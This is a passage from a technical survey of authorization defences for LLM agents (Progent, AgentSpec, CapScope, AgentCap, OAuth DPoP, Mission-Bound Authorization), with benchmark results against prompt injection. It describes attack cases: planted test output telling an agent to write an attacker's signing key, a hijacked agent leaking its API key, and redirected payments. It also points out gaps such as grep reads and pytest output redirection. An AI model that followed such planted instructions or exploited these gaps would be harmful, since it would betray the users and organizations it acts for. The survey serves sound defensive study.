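An organization can also add fixed *generic policies* for all tasks. Progent checks these first and checks the task's rules only if the generic policies neither allow nor forbid the call. A task therefore can't override a generic prohibition or narrow a generic permission. If the company lets its agents read every invoice, Progent never reaches the rule that limits this agent to the third quarter. In Cedar, the task could add a `forbid` rule for the other quarters.

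### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the agent and to write the rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AgentDojo test with a small open-weight model. The table also includes a Claude 3.7 Sonnet run from an earlier version of the Progent paper.

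| Test | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first rules only | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, earlier version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% |

In the main GPT-4o tests, the developers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, so the low attack rates depended on the rules GPT-4o wrote. The developers also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because they consider such attacks outside Progent's scope.

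The latest version of the paper reports, in charts, that the agents still completed their tasks at a high rate. The earlier version gives exact figures for GPT-4o. With no attack, the agent completed 79.4% of AgentDojo tasks without Progent and 76.3% with it. Under attack, Progent raised completion from 53.4% to 61.2%, probably because the agent spent less effort on the attacker's task. Attack success in that version fell from 41.2% to 2.2%.

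Updating the rules during a run helped or hurt depending on which model wrote them. In the earlier version's tests, updates by GPT-4o raised the completion rate on Slack tasks from 61.9% to 90.5% when there was no attack, because the original request often did not show which permissions the agent would need. They also cut the attack success rate on banking tasks from 9.7% to 2.8% by tightening rules that were too broad at first. But when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the rules, updates raised the attack success rate on the same banking tasks from 2.1% to 31.9%. The developers suspect that weaker models add the permissions an attacker wants, and recommend using stronger ones.

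Hand-written rules did better than model-written ones on ASB, where attackers add malicious tools to the agent's list. In the earlier version, 7.3% of attacks succeeded against model-written rules and none against hand-written ones. Most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The hand-written rules allowed only tools that the researchers already knew to be trustworthy, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed. A developer who controls the list of tools may also know which ones are trustworthy. For other kinds of rule, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that writing policies by hand is error-prone, and Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies.

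These tests mostly used attacks that existed before Progent did. Narisetty and colleagues consider that a serious weakness, because earlier defences meant to detect planted instructions, or to train models to ignore them, had also done well on fixed benchmarks. When other researchers designed attacks specifically for twelve of those defences, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Progent has held up better so far. In the re-test, an attack written for Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases, no more often than the ordinary attacks. The developers' own tailored attacks, such as telling the model to permit the attacker's tools, raised the overall success rate to at most 4.0% in the earlier version, though one reached 12.5% on banking tasks. Narisetty and colleagues used only one attack template, against a weak model, and have not yet tried attacks optimized by computer against the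 defence.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, took a different approach, in which each rule describes a situation that calls for intervention. A rule for the invoice task might be:

```
rule @inspect_large_adjustment
trigger post_adjustment
check !is_under_500
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is an event, which can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The *check* is a list of predicates, true-or-false tests that developers write as Python functions. If all are true, AgentSpec carries out the *enforcement*, which can stop the agent, ask the user, run a substitute action or tell the model to reconsider. The last option does not limit the agent from outside the model.

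AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers. The rule above would catch a $520 adjustment but would not stop the agent from changing a supplier's bank details. Cedar and Progent, by contrast, block any action that no rule permits, so they also stop harmful actions that nobody anticipated. However, AgentSpec can respond to events other than tool calls. For example, one of its driving rules increases a car's following distance when another vehicle comes within ten metres.

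The developers tested hand-written rules in three settings. The first used 750 risky programming instructions, of which the agent tried to carry out 422. The paper's results by category add up to 333 flagged programs, or 79% of the 422. Another 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58 raises the figure to 91%, consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly. People inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

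The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. One of these was breakage, where the robot had previously completed 79% of the dangerous instructions. Its completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving simulator, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. The checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of about 10 to 25 seconds for the robot and the programming agent. The paper does not name the models behind the agents. The developers wrote their programming rules from the benchmark's descriptions of each risk, so the results show that the language can express suitable rules, but are weaker evidence of how well its rules would work against unfamiliar hazards.

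Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs that o1 had not seen, and prevented traffic violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned the robot from pouring anything, which would include watering a houseplant.

### What static analysis can prove

Testing a rule set with sample calls can miss the one call that matters. Static analysis examines the rules without running the agent and can cover every possible call. The solver that Progent uses to compare two policies can also answer other questions about them:

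| Question | What the solver looks for | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Can this permission ever apply? | A call that the `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule matches | If someone types the end date as 20250930, no invoice can be in range |
| Do two rules conflict? | A call that matches both a `permit` and a `forbid` rule | A $480 adjustment to a locked invoice |
| Are two versions equivalent? | A call that one version allows and the other denies | `cents < 50000` and `cents <= 49999` are equivalent, but `cents <= 50000` also allows exactly $500 |

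A person still has to interpret the answers. The conflict over locked invoices is deliberate, since the finance department wrote its rule to override others. A conflict that blocked every adjustment would probably be a mistake. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Progent's aids for people who write rules by hand include a tool for finding overlapping conditions.

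This kind of proof requires a fairly simple language. Wu and colleagues say Cedar is defined precisely enough to support it, and Progent's conditions are simple enough to translate into formulas for the solver. AgentSpec's Python predicates can contain loops or call other programs, and no general method can determine what every such function will do. These predicates can check things that Progent cannot express, such as whether a program sends data from an untrusted website to its output, but the developer has to rely more on testing.

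Even a complete proof applies only to the rules as written. If two versions both omit the third-quarter condition, the solver will correctly find them equivalent. An auditor could use the solver to prove that no allowed call changes an invoice from another quarter, but someone has to think of that requirement and state it correctly. The proof also assumes that the ledger's dates are correct, and it doesn't cover what `post_adjustment` actually does. If the accounting system lets that tool change a supplier's bank details through an optional field, the rules above will permit the change as long as the date and amount are in range. The analysis considers one call at a time, so it does not reveal a missing cumulative limit.

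## Capability tokens and host-held capabilities

The Cedar rules for the invoice task apply to anything that runs under the name `invoice-agent`. A capability instead belongs to one holder and specifies a kind of action and the resources or arguments it covers. Two agents that share a login can therefore hold different capabilities, and each can do only what its own capabilities allow.

### Access control lists and capabilities

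An *access control list* organizes permissions by resource, whereas capabilities organize them by holder. The same table, called an access matrix, can represent both:

| | Invoices | Ledger | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | read | read, post | read |
| Invoice agent | read | post | none |
| Payroll agent | none | post | read |

The ledger's access control list is the "Ledger" column, which the accounting system stores with the ledger. It lists everyone who may use the ledger and what they may do with it. The invoice agent's capabilities are the agent's row, which stays with the agent. They let the agent read invoices and post to the ledger, but none covers the payroll.

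Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two approaches are not equivalent, even though the table is the same in both cases. The table shows the permissions at one moment, but security also depends on how programs use their permissions and how those permissions change.

An access control list specifies who may use the ledger, but it does not give the agent a way to refer to it. The agent has to name the ledger separately, usually with a text string that could come from anyone. Tymshare's compiler failed for this reason. A capability avoids the problem by keeping the name and the permission together.

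An access control list also has to name everyone who may use the resource. Administrators can keep the list current for staff accounts, but not for programs that start and stop every few seconds. Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system that treated each running program as a separate user. If an agent starts a helper to check one invoice, the helper normally runs under the same account and gets all of the agent's permissions. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) prefers capabilities for AI agents because agents may be short-lived and often hand work to one another.

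Access control lists are more convenient for an auditor checking who can open the payroll, because the answer is in one list. With capabilities, the auditor has to find every holder.

### Three forms of capability

A capability can be an object reference, a signed token or an entry in a table that the host keeps. The *host* here is the agents' harness.

A program uses an object reference both to identify a resource and to show that it may use that resource. Unix file descriptors come close to this. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a small number and privately records which file the number refers to. The program uses the number to read the file, and cannot reach another file by making up a number. A language model produces only text, so its harness would have to keep the real references and give the model labels for them.

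Each request includes a signed token, and the receiving service checks the issuer's signature. This check detects any change to the token but does not stop anyone from reading or copying it.

With a host-held capability, the agent proposes a call and the host looks in that agent's table for a permission that covers it, so the agent has no token to present.

| Form | What the agent sends | Can the agent leak it? | What planted text can make the agent use |
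|---|---|---|---|
| Object reference | The reference | Not outside the system that maintains it | Any reference the agent holds |
| Signed token | The token and a request | Yes, if the agent can read it | Anything its tokens cover |
| Host-held entry | Only a request | No, because the agent never has it | Anything in its table |

A host-held table still provides ambient authority, because the agent names a file and the host finds a matching permission. But the table can grant far less access than the login behind it, which limits the damage a hijacked agent can do.

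### What a stolen token is worth

Most tokens on the web are *bearer tokens*. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define these as tokens that any party holding them can use without proving that it has a cryptographic key. A thief can therefore do everything the token allows until it expires or someone revokes it.

API keys work the same way. An attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent at METR, an AI research organization, and prompted the agent to reveal the key it used to pay for a language model. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. In another case, an attacker obtained tokens belonging to Drift, a sales platform, and used them to enter the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organizations,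 according to The Hacker News' *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (2026). Multi-factor authentication did not help, because it protects logins and the attacker never had to log in.

A *key-bound token* works only with a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard way to do this. The agent's software generates a private key, which it never sends out, and a matching public key. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the software sends the token and a short proof signed with the private key. The proof includes the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server checks that these details match the request and that the signature matches the token's public key.

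| What the attacker obtains | Bearer token | DPoP token |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | Full use | No use, if the private key cannot leave the device |
| The token and one captured proof | Full use | Repeated requests to the same address for seconds or minutes, unless the server rejects reused proofs |
| The token and a stock of proofs dated in the future | Full use | Use until the token expires, unless the server requires a fresh random value in each proof |
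| Control of the software that signs the proofs | Full use | Full use while that software is online |

Binding a token to a key does little against prompt injection. An attacker who hijacks the invoice agent doesn't need to steal its token, because the harness will attach the token to the attacker's call and sign a valid proof. The proof also doesn't cover the request body, which would normally contain the adjustment amount, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone from changing $480 to $4,800 in transit.

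Key-binding would have helped METR only if the agent could not also have revealed the private key. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore propose a *credential wallet*, a separate program that holds the keys and signs requests for the agent. The language model never receives a key, so no prompt can make it repeat one. They also recommend that the wallet give the same message for every refusal, since detailed explanations could help an attacker discover its rules. Their paper reports no measurements of how well the wallet resists attack.

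### CapScope

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system of host-held capabilities for coding agents that share a job. An *orchestrator* plans the work and delegates parts of it to sub-agents, such as a *runner* that runs tests and a *patcher* that edits the code.

CapScope writes a capability as Cap[*e*, *φ*]. The effect type *e* is Read, Write or Exec, where Exec means running a command. The *scope predicate* *φ* is a true-or-false test of a call's arguments. If eff(*t*) is the effect type of tool *t*, and *a* stands for the arguments, then:

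Cap[*e*, *φ*] covers the call (*t*, *a*) if eff(*t*) = *e* and *φ*(*a*) is true.

For Read and Write, the predicate tests whether a file is inside a permitted folder. The host first works out the file's real location, because a path such as `src/../.env` starts in the `src` folder but leads out of it. For Exec, the predicate tests a command. The host splits a compound command into parts, and every part must either be a reading or navigation command, such as `ls`, or begin with permitted words. Permission to run `pytest`, a Python testing program, therefore covers `pytest tests/test_auth.py` but not `pytest && curl example.com`. The host also rejects any command that inserts the output of another command.

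Three rules determine what each agent may do:

- **Mint** creates the permissions for the whole task. Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model receives the user's request and a list of file names and proposes what the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling, *D*.
- **Derive** gives permissions to a sub-agent. The orchestrator requests a set of capabilities, and the host keeps those that fit within *D* and drops the rest. Cap[*e*, *φ′*] fits within Cap[*e*, *φ*] if *φ* accepts every argument that *φ′* accepts.
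- **Invoke** checks each call. The host runs the call only if a capability in that agent's own store covers it.

The orchestrator can give a sub-agent permissions that the orchestrator itself cannot use. For example, a read-only orchestrator can let the patcher write if the ceiling includes writing. CapScope can also ask the user to approve an extra permission during the task, but this feature was turned off in the tests. Like Conseca, CapScope trusts file names when it sets the initial limits, and the tests did not include file names with hidden instructions.

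### Why a runner and a patcher need separate permissions

Suppose a developer asks the agents to fix the failing tests for a login system. The whole task requires reading the project, editing files in `src` and running tests. The runner only needs to read the `tests` folder and run `pytest`, so the orchestrator requests those two permissions for it.

An attacker has altered one of the tests so that it prints a message that seems to come from the project's build system. According to the message, the signing key has changed and someone must write the new one into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens.

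The runner reads this message and tries to make the change. A general list of forbidden actions would probably allow it, because the target is an ordinary source file. A policy written for this task and shared by all the agents would also allow it, because the patcher needs permission to write to `src` to repair the code, and the runner would have the same permission. CapScope blocks the change because the runner has no Write capability, but it still lets the patcher write to `src`.

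The invoice task could use the same division, with one agent reading the suppliers' invoices and another posting the adjustments. Text hidden in an invoice could then hijack the first agent, but that agent could not post adjustments. It might still pass false information to the second agent.

### How well CapScope works

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in the README, an `AGENTS.md` file that gives agents instructions, a reusable prompt called a skill file, a code comment or test output. The instruction asked for something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's utilities. The researchers ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four kinds of authorization, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

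| Authorization | Injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions beyond the login | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs, but the host blocked every attempt in 31 of them. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, and Bouras and colleagues attribute them to the permissions that sub-agents received. Some permissions were broader than the subtask required, such as write access to a whole folder instead of one file. Planted text could also influence how the orchestrator described a subtask, so that the sub-agent received the permission the attacker wanted. The ceiling could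 not prevent this because it already included the action.

CapScope may have gained more by restricting the orchestrator than by separating the runner from the patcher. Of the 33 attacks that succeeded under the shared task policy, 25 came through the README, `AGENTS.md` and skill files, which the orchestrator normally reads. Only 4 came through test output, the route in the login example.

In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the language model had left permission to edit the source code out of the ceiling. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The other three ended with working code but ran out of time. Runs with CapScope took on average more than twice as long as runs without restrictions, partly because agents often retried the attacker's action after a refusal. A user could have stopped those retries, but the test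 involved no humans.

These results cover one model and five simple bugs. A large change to a program would be harder to predict from a request and a list of file names, so the ceiling would probably omit necessary permissions more often.

CapScope also does not keep data confidential. The Read predicate applies only to the dedicated file-reading tool, so an agent can read files outside its permitted folders with `grep`, a search command that CapScope always allows. An agent that may read one file and write another can also copy secrets from the first to the second. Preventing this copying requires control over where information goes after an agent has read it.

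Permitted commands can also cause harm. `pytest` runs code from the project, and CapScope does not check what that code does, even if an attacker wrote some of it. CapScope also ignores redirections, which send a command's output to a file. Going by the paper's description, the runner could execute `pytest > src/auth/keys.py` and overwrite the key file without a Write capability. Bouras and colleagues leave redirections and the internal behaviour of permitted commands to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach. Withholding a Write capability from the runner therefore protects files reliably only if such a sandbox is in place.

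### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed tokens to authorize tool calls. Its system, AgentCap, sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a short-lived token for it. A gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

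The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not cut the agent off because of earlier behaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the system's catalogue.
3. Security-sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows this capability for the purpose that the agent has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens, in the same session, for every capability that this one depends on.
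7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others in the session.

AgentCap calls the declared purpose an "intent", but it is only a label, such as `pay_bill`, that the model chooses from a fixed list. A hijacked model can choose whichever label the policy accepts. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the label is not evidence of good behaviour. They use it to stop the agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another.

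Checking an action's arguments does more to stop an attacker than checking only the action and its declared purpose. Suppose a user asks an agent to send $200 to a friend and gives the friend's account number. While checking past transactions, the agent reads a planted instruction to use a different account. The action and declared purpose are still legitimate, so a token that only allowed payments would also allow the redirected payment.

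AgentCap prevents this by tracking *argument provenance*, meaning where an argument's value came from. The person who writes the policy marks the user's request and selected application fields as trusted, and marks free text such as transaction notes as untrusted. They also list the arguments that need protection. AgentCap's sample payment policy protects only the recipient argument. The engine does not issue a token if the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, but it accepts the number if it also appears in the user's request.

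This check depends on someone labelling the right fields. If the user asks the agent to pay an attached bill, the correct account number may appear only in the bill. Treating the bill as untrusted would block the payment, but trusting it would let anyone who can send the user a bill choose the recipient. The sample policy also does not protect the amount, so a planted note could still cause the agent to send the friend $2,000.

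### The trust score

Each agent in AgentCap has a trust score *t* between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 by default. It changes after each call:

- After a normal call, *t* becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*).
- After an anomaly, *t* becomes 0.7*t*.

An anomaly is either a refusal by the policy engine or a completed call that the surrounding software marked as suspicious. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The second removes the agent's write permissions, and the third revokes all its tokens and cuts it off. An attacker using a hijacked agent to look for gaps in the policy therefore has only a few attempts.

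The score can also penalize an honest agent. AgentCap's sample payment policy requires a score of at least 0.8, which is also the default starting score. A single refused call would therefore block the agent from making payments, and the agent would then need 79 normal calls in a row to return to 0.8. An attacker might stop legitimate payments by planting text that provokes a refusal.

Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. AgentCap cut off a misbehaving agent after 1 to 10 anomalies. It always allowed the one legitimate request in each trial, but that is too few requests to show how often the score would block useful work.

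### How well AgentCap works

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on the 949 attacked cases in a newer version of AgentDojo and the 1,054 in InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. They ran each test with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4.

| Test | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
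| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o (three of 97 tasks) and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4 (seven tasks). On InjecAgent, the reductions were 11.7 points (six of 51 tasks) and 5.9 points (three tasks). Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so they cannot say how much of these differences was due to chance. A second run could easily change a difference of three tasks, but the fall in attack success is far too large to dismiss as chance.

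Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. Some only required the agent to write something in its reply, which AgentCap does not check. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect, or inserted a value through a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted. A policy author who noticed these last two gaps could close them.

AgentCap also did better than Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, agents using AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks without an attack and 74.88% under attack, compared with 68.04% and 59.64% for Progent. AgentCap also had the lower attack success rate. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's rules often listed the argument values that the model predicted, so they blocked legitimate values missing from the list.

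However, the two systems got their policies in different ways, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of AgentCap's tokens from the benefit of a carefully prepared policy. Progent had the agent's own model write rules during the run. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies before testing, using the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks. They included nothing about particular attacks, but they knew which kinds of legitimate task to expect. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's record of which tool each task requires. A company may have a similar list for a narrow job such as invoice reconciliation, but probably not for a general assistant. The comparison also restored two attacks that Progent's released software disables.

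A smaller test gives some evidence about the individual checks. AgentCap completed the intended task and blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler version that limited only the lifetime of permissions and the number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its limit, because it could not distinguish an attacker's call from a legitimate one.

AgentCap can also search a policy for dangerous combinations before anyone uses it, such as access to private data together with the ability to send messages outside the company. In a customer service policy with eight capabilities, it checked all 28 pairs and found no dangerous pair that an agent could hold. It also found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the conditions for doing so contradicted each other.

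Issuing a token typically took 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, far less time than a language model needs to choose a call. Writing and maintaining the policy is likely to be a much larger burden, but Suresh and Gao did not measure that work.

### The invoice task as a token

The invoice task needs at least two tokens, one for reading invoices and one for posting adjustments. The table shows a posting token based on AgentCap's format, with two extra fields at the end.

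| Field | Example value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | `adj-0417` | Lets the gateway count uses and recognize a revoked token |
| Agent | `invoice-agent-2` | Prevents another agent from using the token |
| Action | `post_adjustment` | Excludes payments and changes to bank details |
| Resource | `invoices/2026-Q3` | Limits the token to the third quarter |
| Declared purpose | `reconcile_invoices` | Must be on the policy's list for this action |
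| Session | `session-88` | Keeps the token within this task |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 | Records the agent's standing |
| Time of issue | 14:02:00 | Starts the token's lifetime |
| Expiry | 14:02:30 | Leaves a thief little time |
| Call budget | 1 | Allows one adjustment |
| Prerequisites | `read_invoice` | Requires a valid reading token |
| Exclusion groups | `financial_write` | Prevents forbidden combinations with other tokens |
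| Audit record | `log-5521` | Links to the decision to issue the token |
| *Extra:* public key | Fingerprint of the agent's key | Makes a stolen token useless without the private key |
| *Extra:* amount in cents | More than −50,000 and less than 50,000 | Enforces the $500 limit in both directions |

Suppose the agent wants to post a $480 adjustment against an August invoice. The policy engine checks its seven conditions and signs the token. The gateway then verifies the signature, the agent, the expiry time and the remaining budget, and checks that the action and resource match the call. With the two extra fields, it would also verify the agent's key and the amount. A $740 adjustment would fail the amount check.

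Without that extra field, the token would allow the $740 adjustment. AgentCap's budget counts calls, so a budget of 1 permits a single entry of any size. Its policy language has no field for a numerical limit on an argument. Argument provenance cannot replace the limit, because the agent calculates each adjustment from the invoice and the ledger, and the correct amount will usually not appear in the manager's request. A policy that protected the amount and trusted only her request would reject nearly every adjustment.

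One solution is to keep the limit in an allowed rule set at the gateway, where Cedar or Progent could check it. Another is to issue a token for one exact action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes tokens that contain a *hash* of the proposed action, a short code that changes if any detail of the action does. A token for a $480 adjustment to one invoice won't work for $740 or for another invoice. The token also includes a hash of the records behind the decision, so it becomes invalid if someone changes the invoice in the meantime. But the issuer has to check the $500 limit before signing, and the agent has to work out every detail of the adjustment before it can get a token.

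A host-held capability can include the limit directly. CapScope itself handles only files and commands, but the same notation could express the posting permission for an invoice *i* and an amount *a* as Cap[Post, *φ*], where:

*φ*(*i*, *a*) is true if 1 July ≤ issued(*i*) ≤ 30 September and −500 < *a* < 500.

The host would look up the issue date in the ledger, and the agent would have no token to lose. This works well if the host controls every route to the accounting system. If another company runs that system, the company sees only the host's login and must trust that the host checked the call. A signed token lets the company verify the permission itself, if it knows the issuer's public key and understands all the fields.

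## Authorization grants, task approvals and payment mandates

A valid signature on the invoice agent's token shows the accounting system who issued the token, but the system also needs an authorization grant to confirm that the finance manager agreed to the task.

### Two meanings of "grant"

OAuth 2.0 has four roles. The manager is the *resource owner*, who can give others access to her account. The agent's harness is the *client*. The *authorization server* prompts her for approval and issues tokens. The *resource server*, here the accounting system, receives the tokens and carries out requests. One company may run both servers.

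In the core standard, RFC 6749, a grant is a credential that the client exchanges for an access token. The usual kind is an *authorization code*. For tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, the exchange runs roughly as follows, according to Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers*:

1. The client makes up a secret. It then sends the manager's browser to the authorization server with a hash of the secret and the address of the service it wants to use.
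2. She signs in and approves the request. The server sends a code back through her browser.
3. The client sends the code and the secret straight to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token for that one service.
4. The client attaches the token to its requests, and the service checks that the token was meant for it.

A thief who intercepts the code in the browser cannot use it without the secret. The client may also receive a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the manager again.

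The other meaning comes from grant management, an OAuth extension from the OpenID Foundation, where a grant is a lasting record of what somebody agreed to. An authorized party can look up this record and revoke it. If the manager changes her mind, cancelling a code that the client has already exchanged does nothing by itself, but revoking the record should stop the server from issuing more tokens.

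### Scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

A client usually asks for access by listing *scopes*, short labels such as `invoices.read` or `journal-entries.write`. The service decides in advance what each label covers. It could create a label for adjustments under $500 to third-quarter invoices, but it would then need another label for each other combination of limit and quarter.

Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let the client send structured objects instead. An accounting provider could define one like this:

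```
{
  "type": "ledger_adjustment",
  "locations": ["https://accounts.example.com"],
  "actions": ["post"],
  "invoice_quarter": "2026-Q3",
  "amount_below": { "value": "500.00", "currency": "USD" }
}
```

The standard defines `type`, `locations` and `actions`, and the provider defines the rest. The authorization server can show these limits to the manager and include them in the token. However, as McGuinness points out, there is no central registry of types, so another provider might describe the same permission differently.

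The accounting system also has to read the new objects. Mission-Bound Authorization, McGuinness's proposal and the source of the earlier invoice example, also allows a token to contain old-style scopes. A system that reads only scopes will let the agent write journal entries without applying the $500 limit. A system that follows the proposal must refuse any request whose limits it cannot enforce, because ignoring a limit would widen the permission.

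McGuinness argues for adding something more mainly because Rich Authorization Requests describe permissions but not the task behind them. If the manager cancels the reconciliation halfway through, the agent may still hold one refresh token for the accounting system and another for email. Neither token refers to the reconciliation, so each remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

### Mission-Bound Authorization

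The proposal adds a *Mission*, a lasting record of an approved task. Every token for the task refers to the Mission, and the authorization server issues new tokens only while the Mission is active.

The client first submits a description of the task, called the *Mission Intent*. In the invoice example, the Intent expires on 31 December 2026, requires the approver to use multi-factor authentication and limits the server to issuing tokens 200 times. The client sends the Intent directly to the authorization server, not through the browser, where someone could tamper with it. The server rejects any top-level field it doesn't recognize, so a client cannot add one that looks like the server's own output.

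The server uses the Intent to derive an *Authority Set*, a list of permissions in the format of Rich Authorization Requests. In the invoice example, these are the read and write permissions discussed earlier. The Intent includes no proposed permissions for the server to narrow, so the server has to rely on its own policy and the English text.

The server then authenticates the approver and shows her the derived permissions, with the goal and expiry date as context. A screen that shows only the goal does not comply, because nothing guarantees that the permissions match the goal. The screen must also visibly separate the client's text from the server's. Otherwise a malicious client could write "This agent can only read invoices" in the goal, and the approver might mistake it for the server's summary.

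The approver can be someone other than the person whose authority the agent will use. An administrator can approve a Mission on the manager's behalf if company policy allows it, and the screen must then name the manager. The Mission records only one approver, so a company that requires two has to obtain and record the other approval separately.

If the manager agrees, the server computes a hash of the Intent and a hash of the Authority Set. It then creates the Mission and returns an authorization code tied to it. A Mission therefore involves both kinds of grant, because the client exchanges the code for its first tokens and the Mission remains as the record.

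Each access token contains the approved permissions or a narrower set, along with the Mission's identifier and the hash of the Authority Set. In the example, a token lasts five minutes. Whenever the client asks for another, the server checks the Mission's state:

| State | How the Mission enters it | Can the server issue tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The approver agrees | Yes |
| Revoked | The manager, the approver or an administrator cancels it | No |
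| Expired | The end date passes | No |

A revoked or expired Mission cannot become active again. The authorization server has to check the Mission's state and issue the token in a single operation, so that it cannot issue a token for a Mission that was cancelled after the check. The client's existing tokens keep working until they expire, unless the accounting system checks the Mission's current state with the authorization server.

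If the agent uses its five-minute tokens one after another, the limit of 200 lets it work for at most 16 hours and 40 minutes, but does not restrict how much it can do in that time. McGuinness acknowledges that an active Mission can become ambient authority for individual actions, and leaves checking each action to a separate layer.

Many tasks don't need a Mission. McGuinness advises against one when a single request is enough or the credential lasts only as long as the task. If the agent can reconcile the invoices in ten minutes, one short-lived token with detailed permissions would probably protect the company almost as well. A Mission is more useful for a reconciliation that takes weeks and involves several services, because cancelling the Mission stops new tokens for all of them.

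### A valid and an invalid narrowing

An agent that only needs to read should not have permission to write. In McGuinness's example, the client uses its refresh token to request a read-only access token. The server leaves out the write permission and copies the read permission, including its limits on issue dates.

The server can also tighten a permission, but it has to apply the subset rule described earlier, under which no limit may disappear or become looser. Two attempts to narrow the read permission show how the rule works:

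| | Approved permission | Valid narrowing | Invalid narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Accounting system | Accounting system | Accounting system |
| Action | Read invoices | Read invoices | Read invoices |
| Earliest issue date | 1 July | 1 August | No limit |
| Latest issue date | 30 September | 31 August | 31 August |

The valid version covers only August, which falls within the quarter. The invalid version ends earlier than the approved permission but has no start date, so it would also cover every invoice from before the quarter. The server must therefore refuse to issue this token.

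Some comparisons fail even when the new permission is narrower in practice. For example, a €100 ceiling does not count as narrower than a $500 one, because the rule does not convert currencies.

The server can also include a Cedar policy in the Authority Set, but it cannot narrow the policy. The OAuth format for Cedar policies does not define when one policy is a subset of another, so McGuinness requires the server to issue the policy exactly as approved. Progent's solver makes such comparisons for its own rules, which suggests that the restriction is due more to the missing definition than to a fundamental difficulty in comparing policies.

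### What the two hashes prove

For an authorization server with address *s*, the hashes are:

- `intent_hash` = SHA-256(canonical(["mission-intent", *s*, Mission Intent]))
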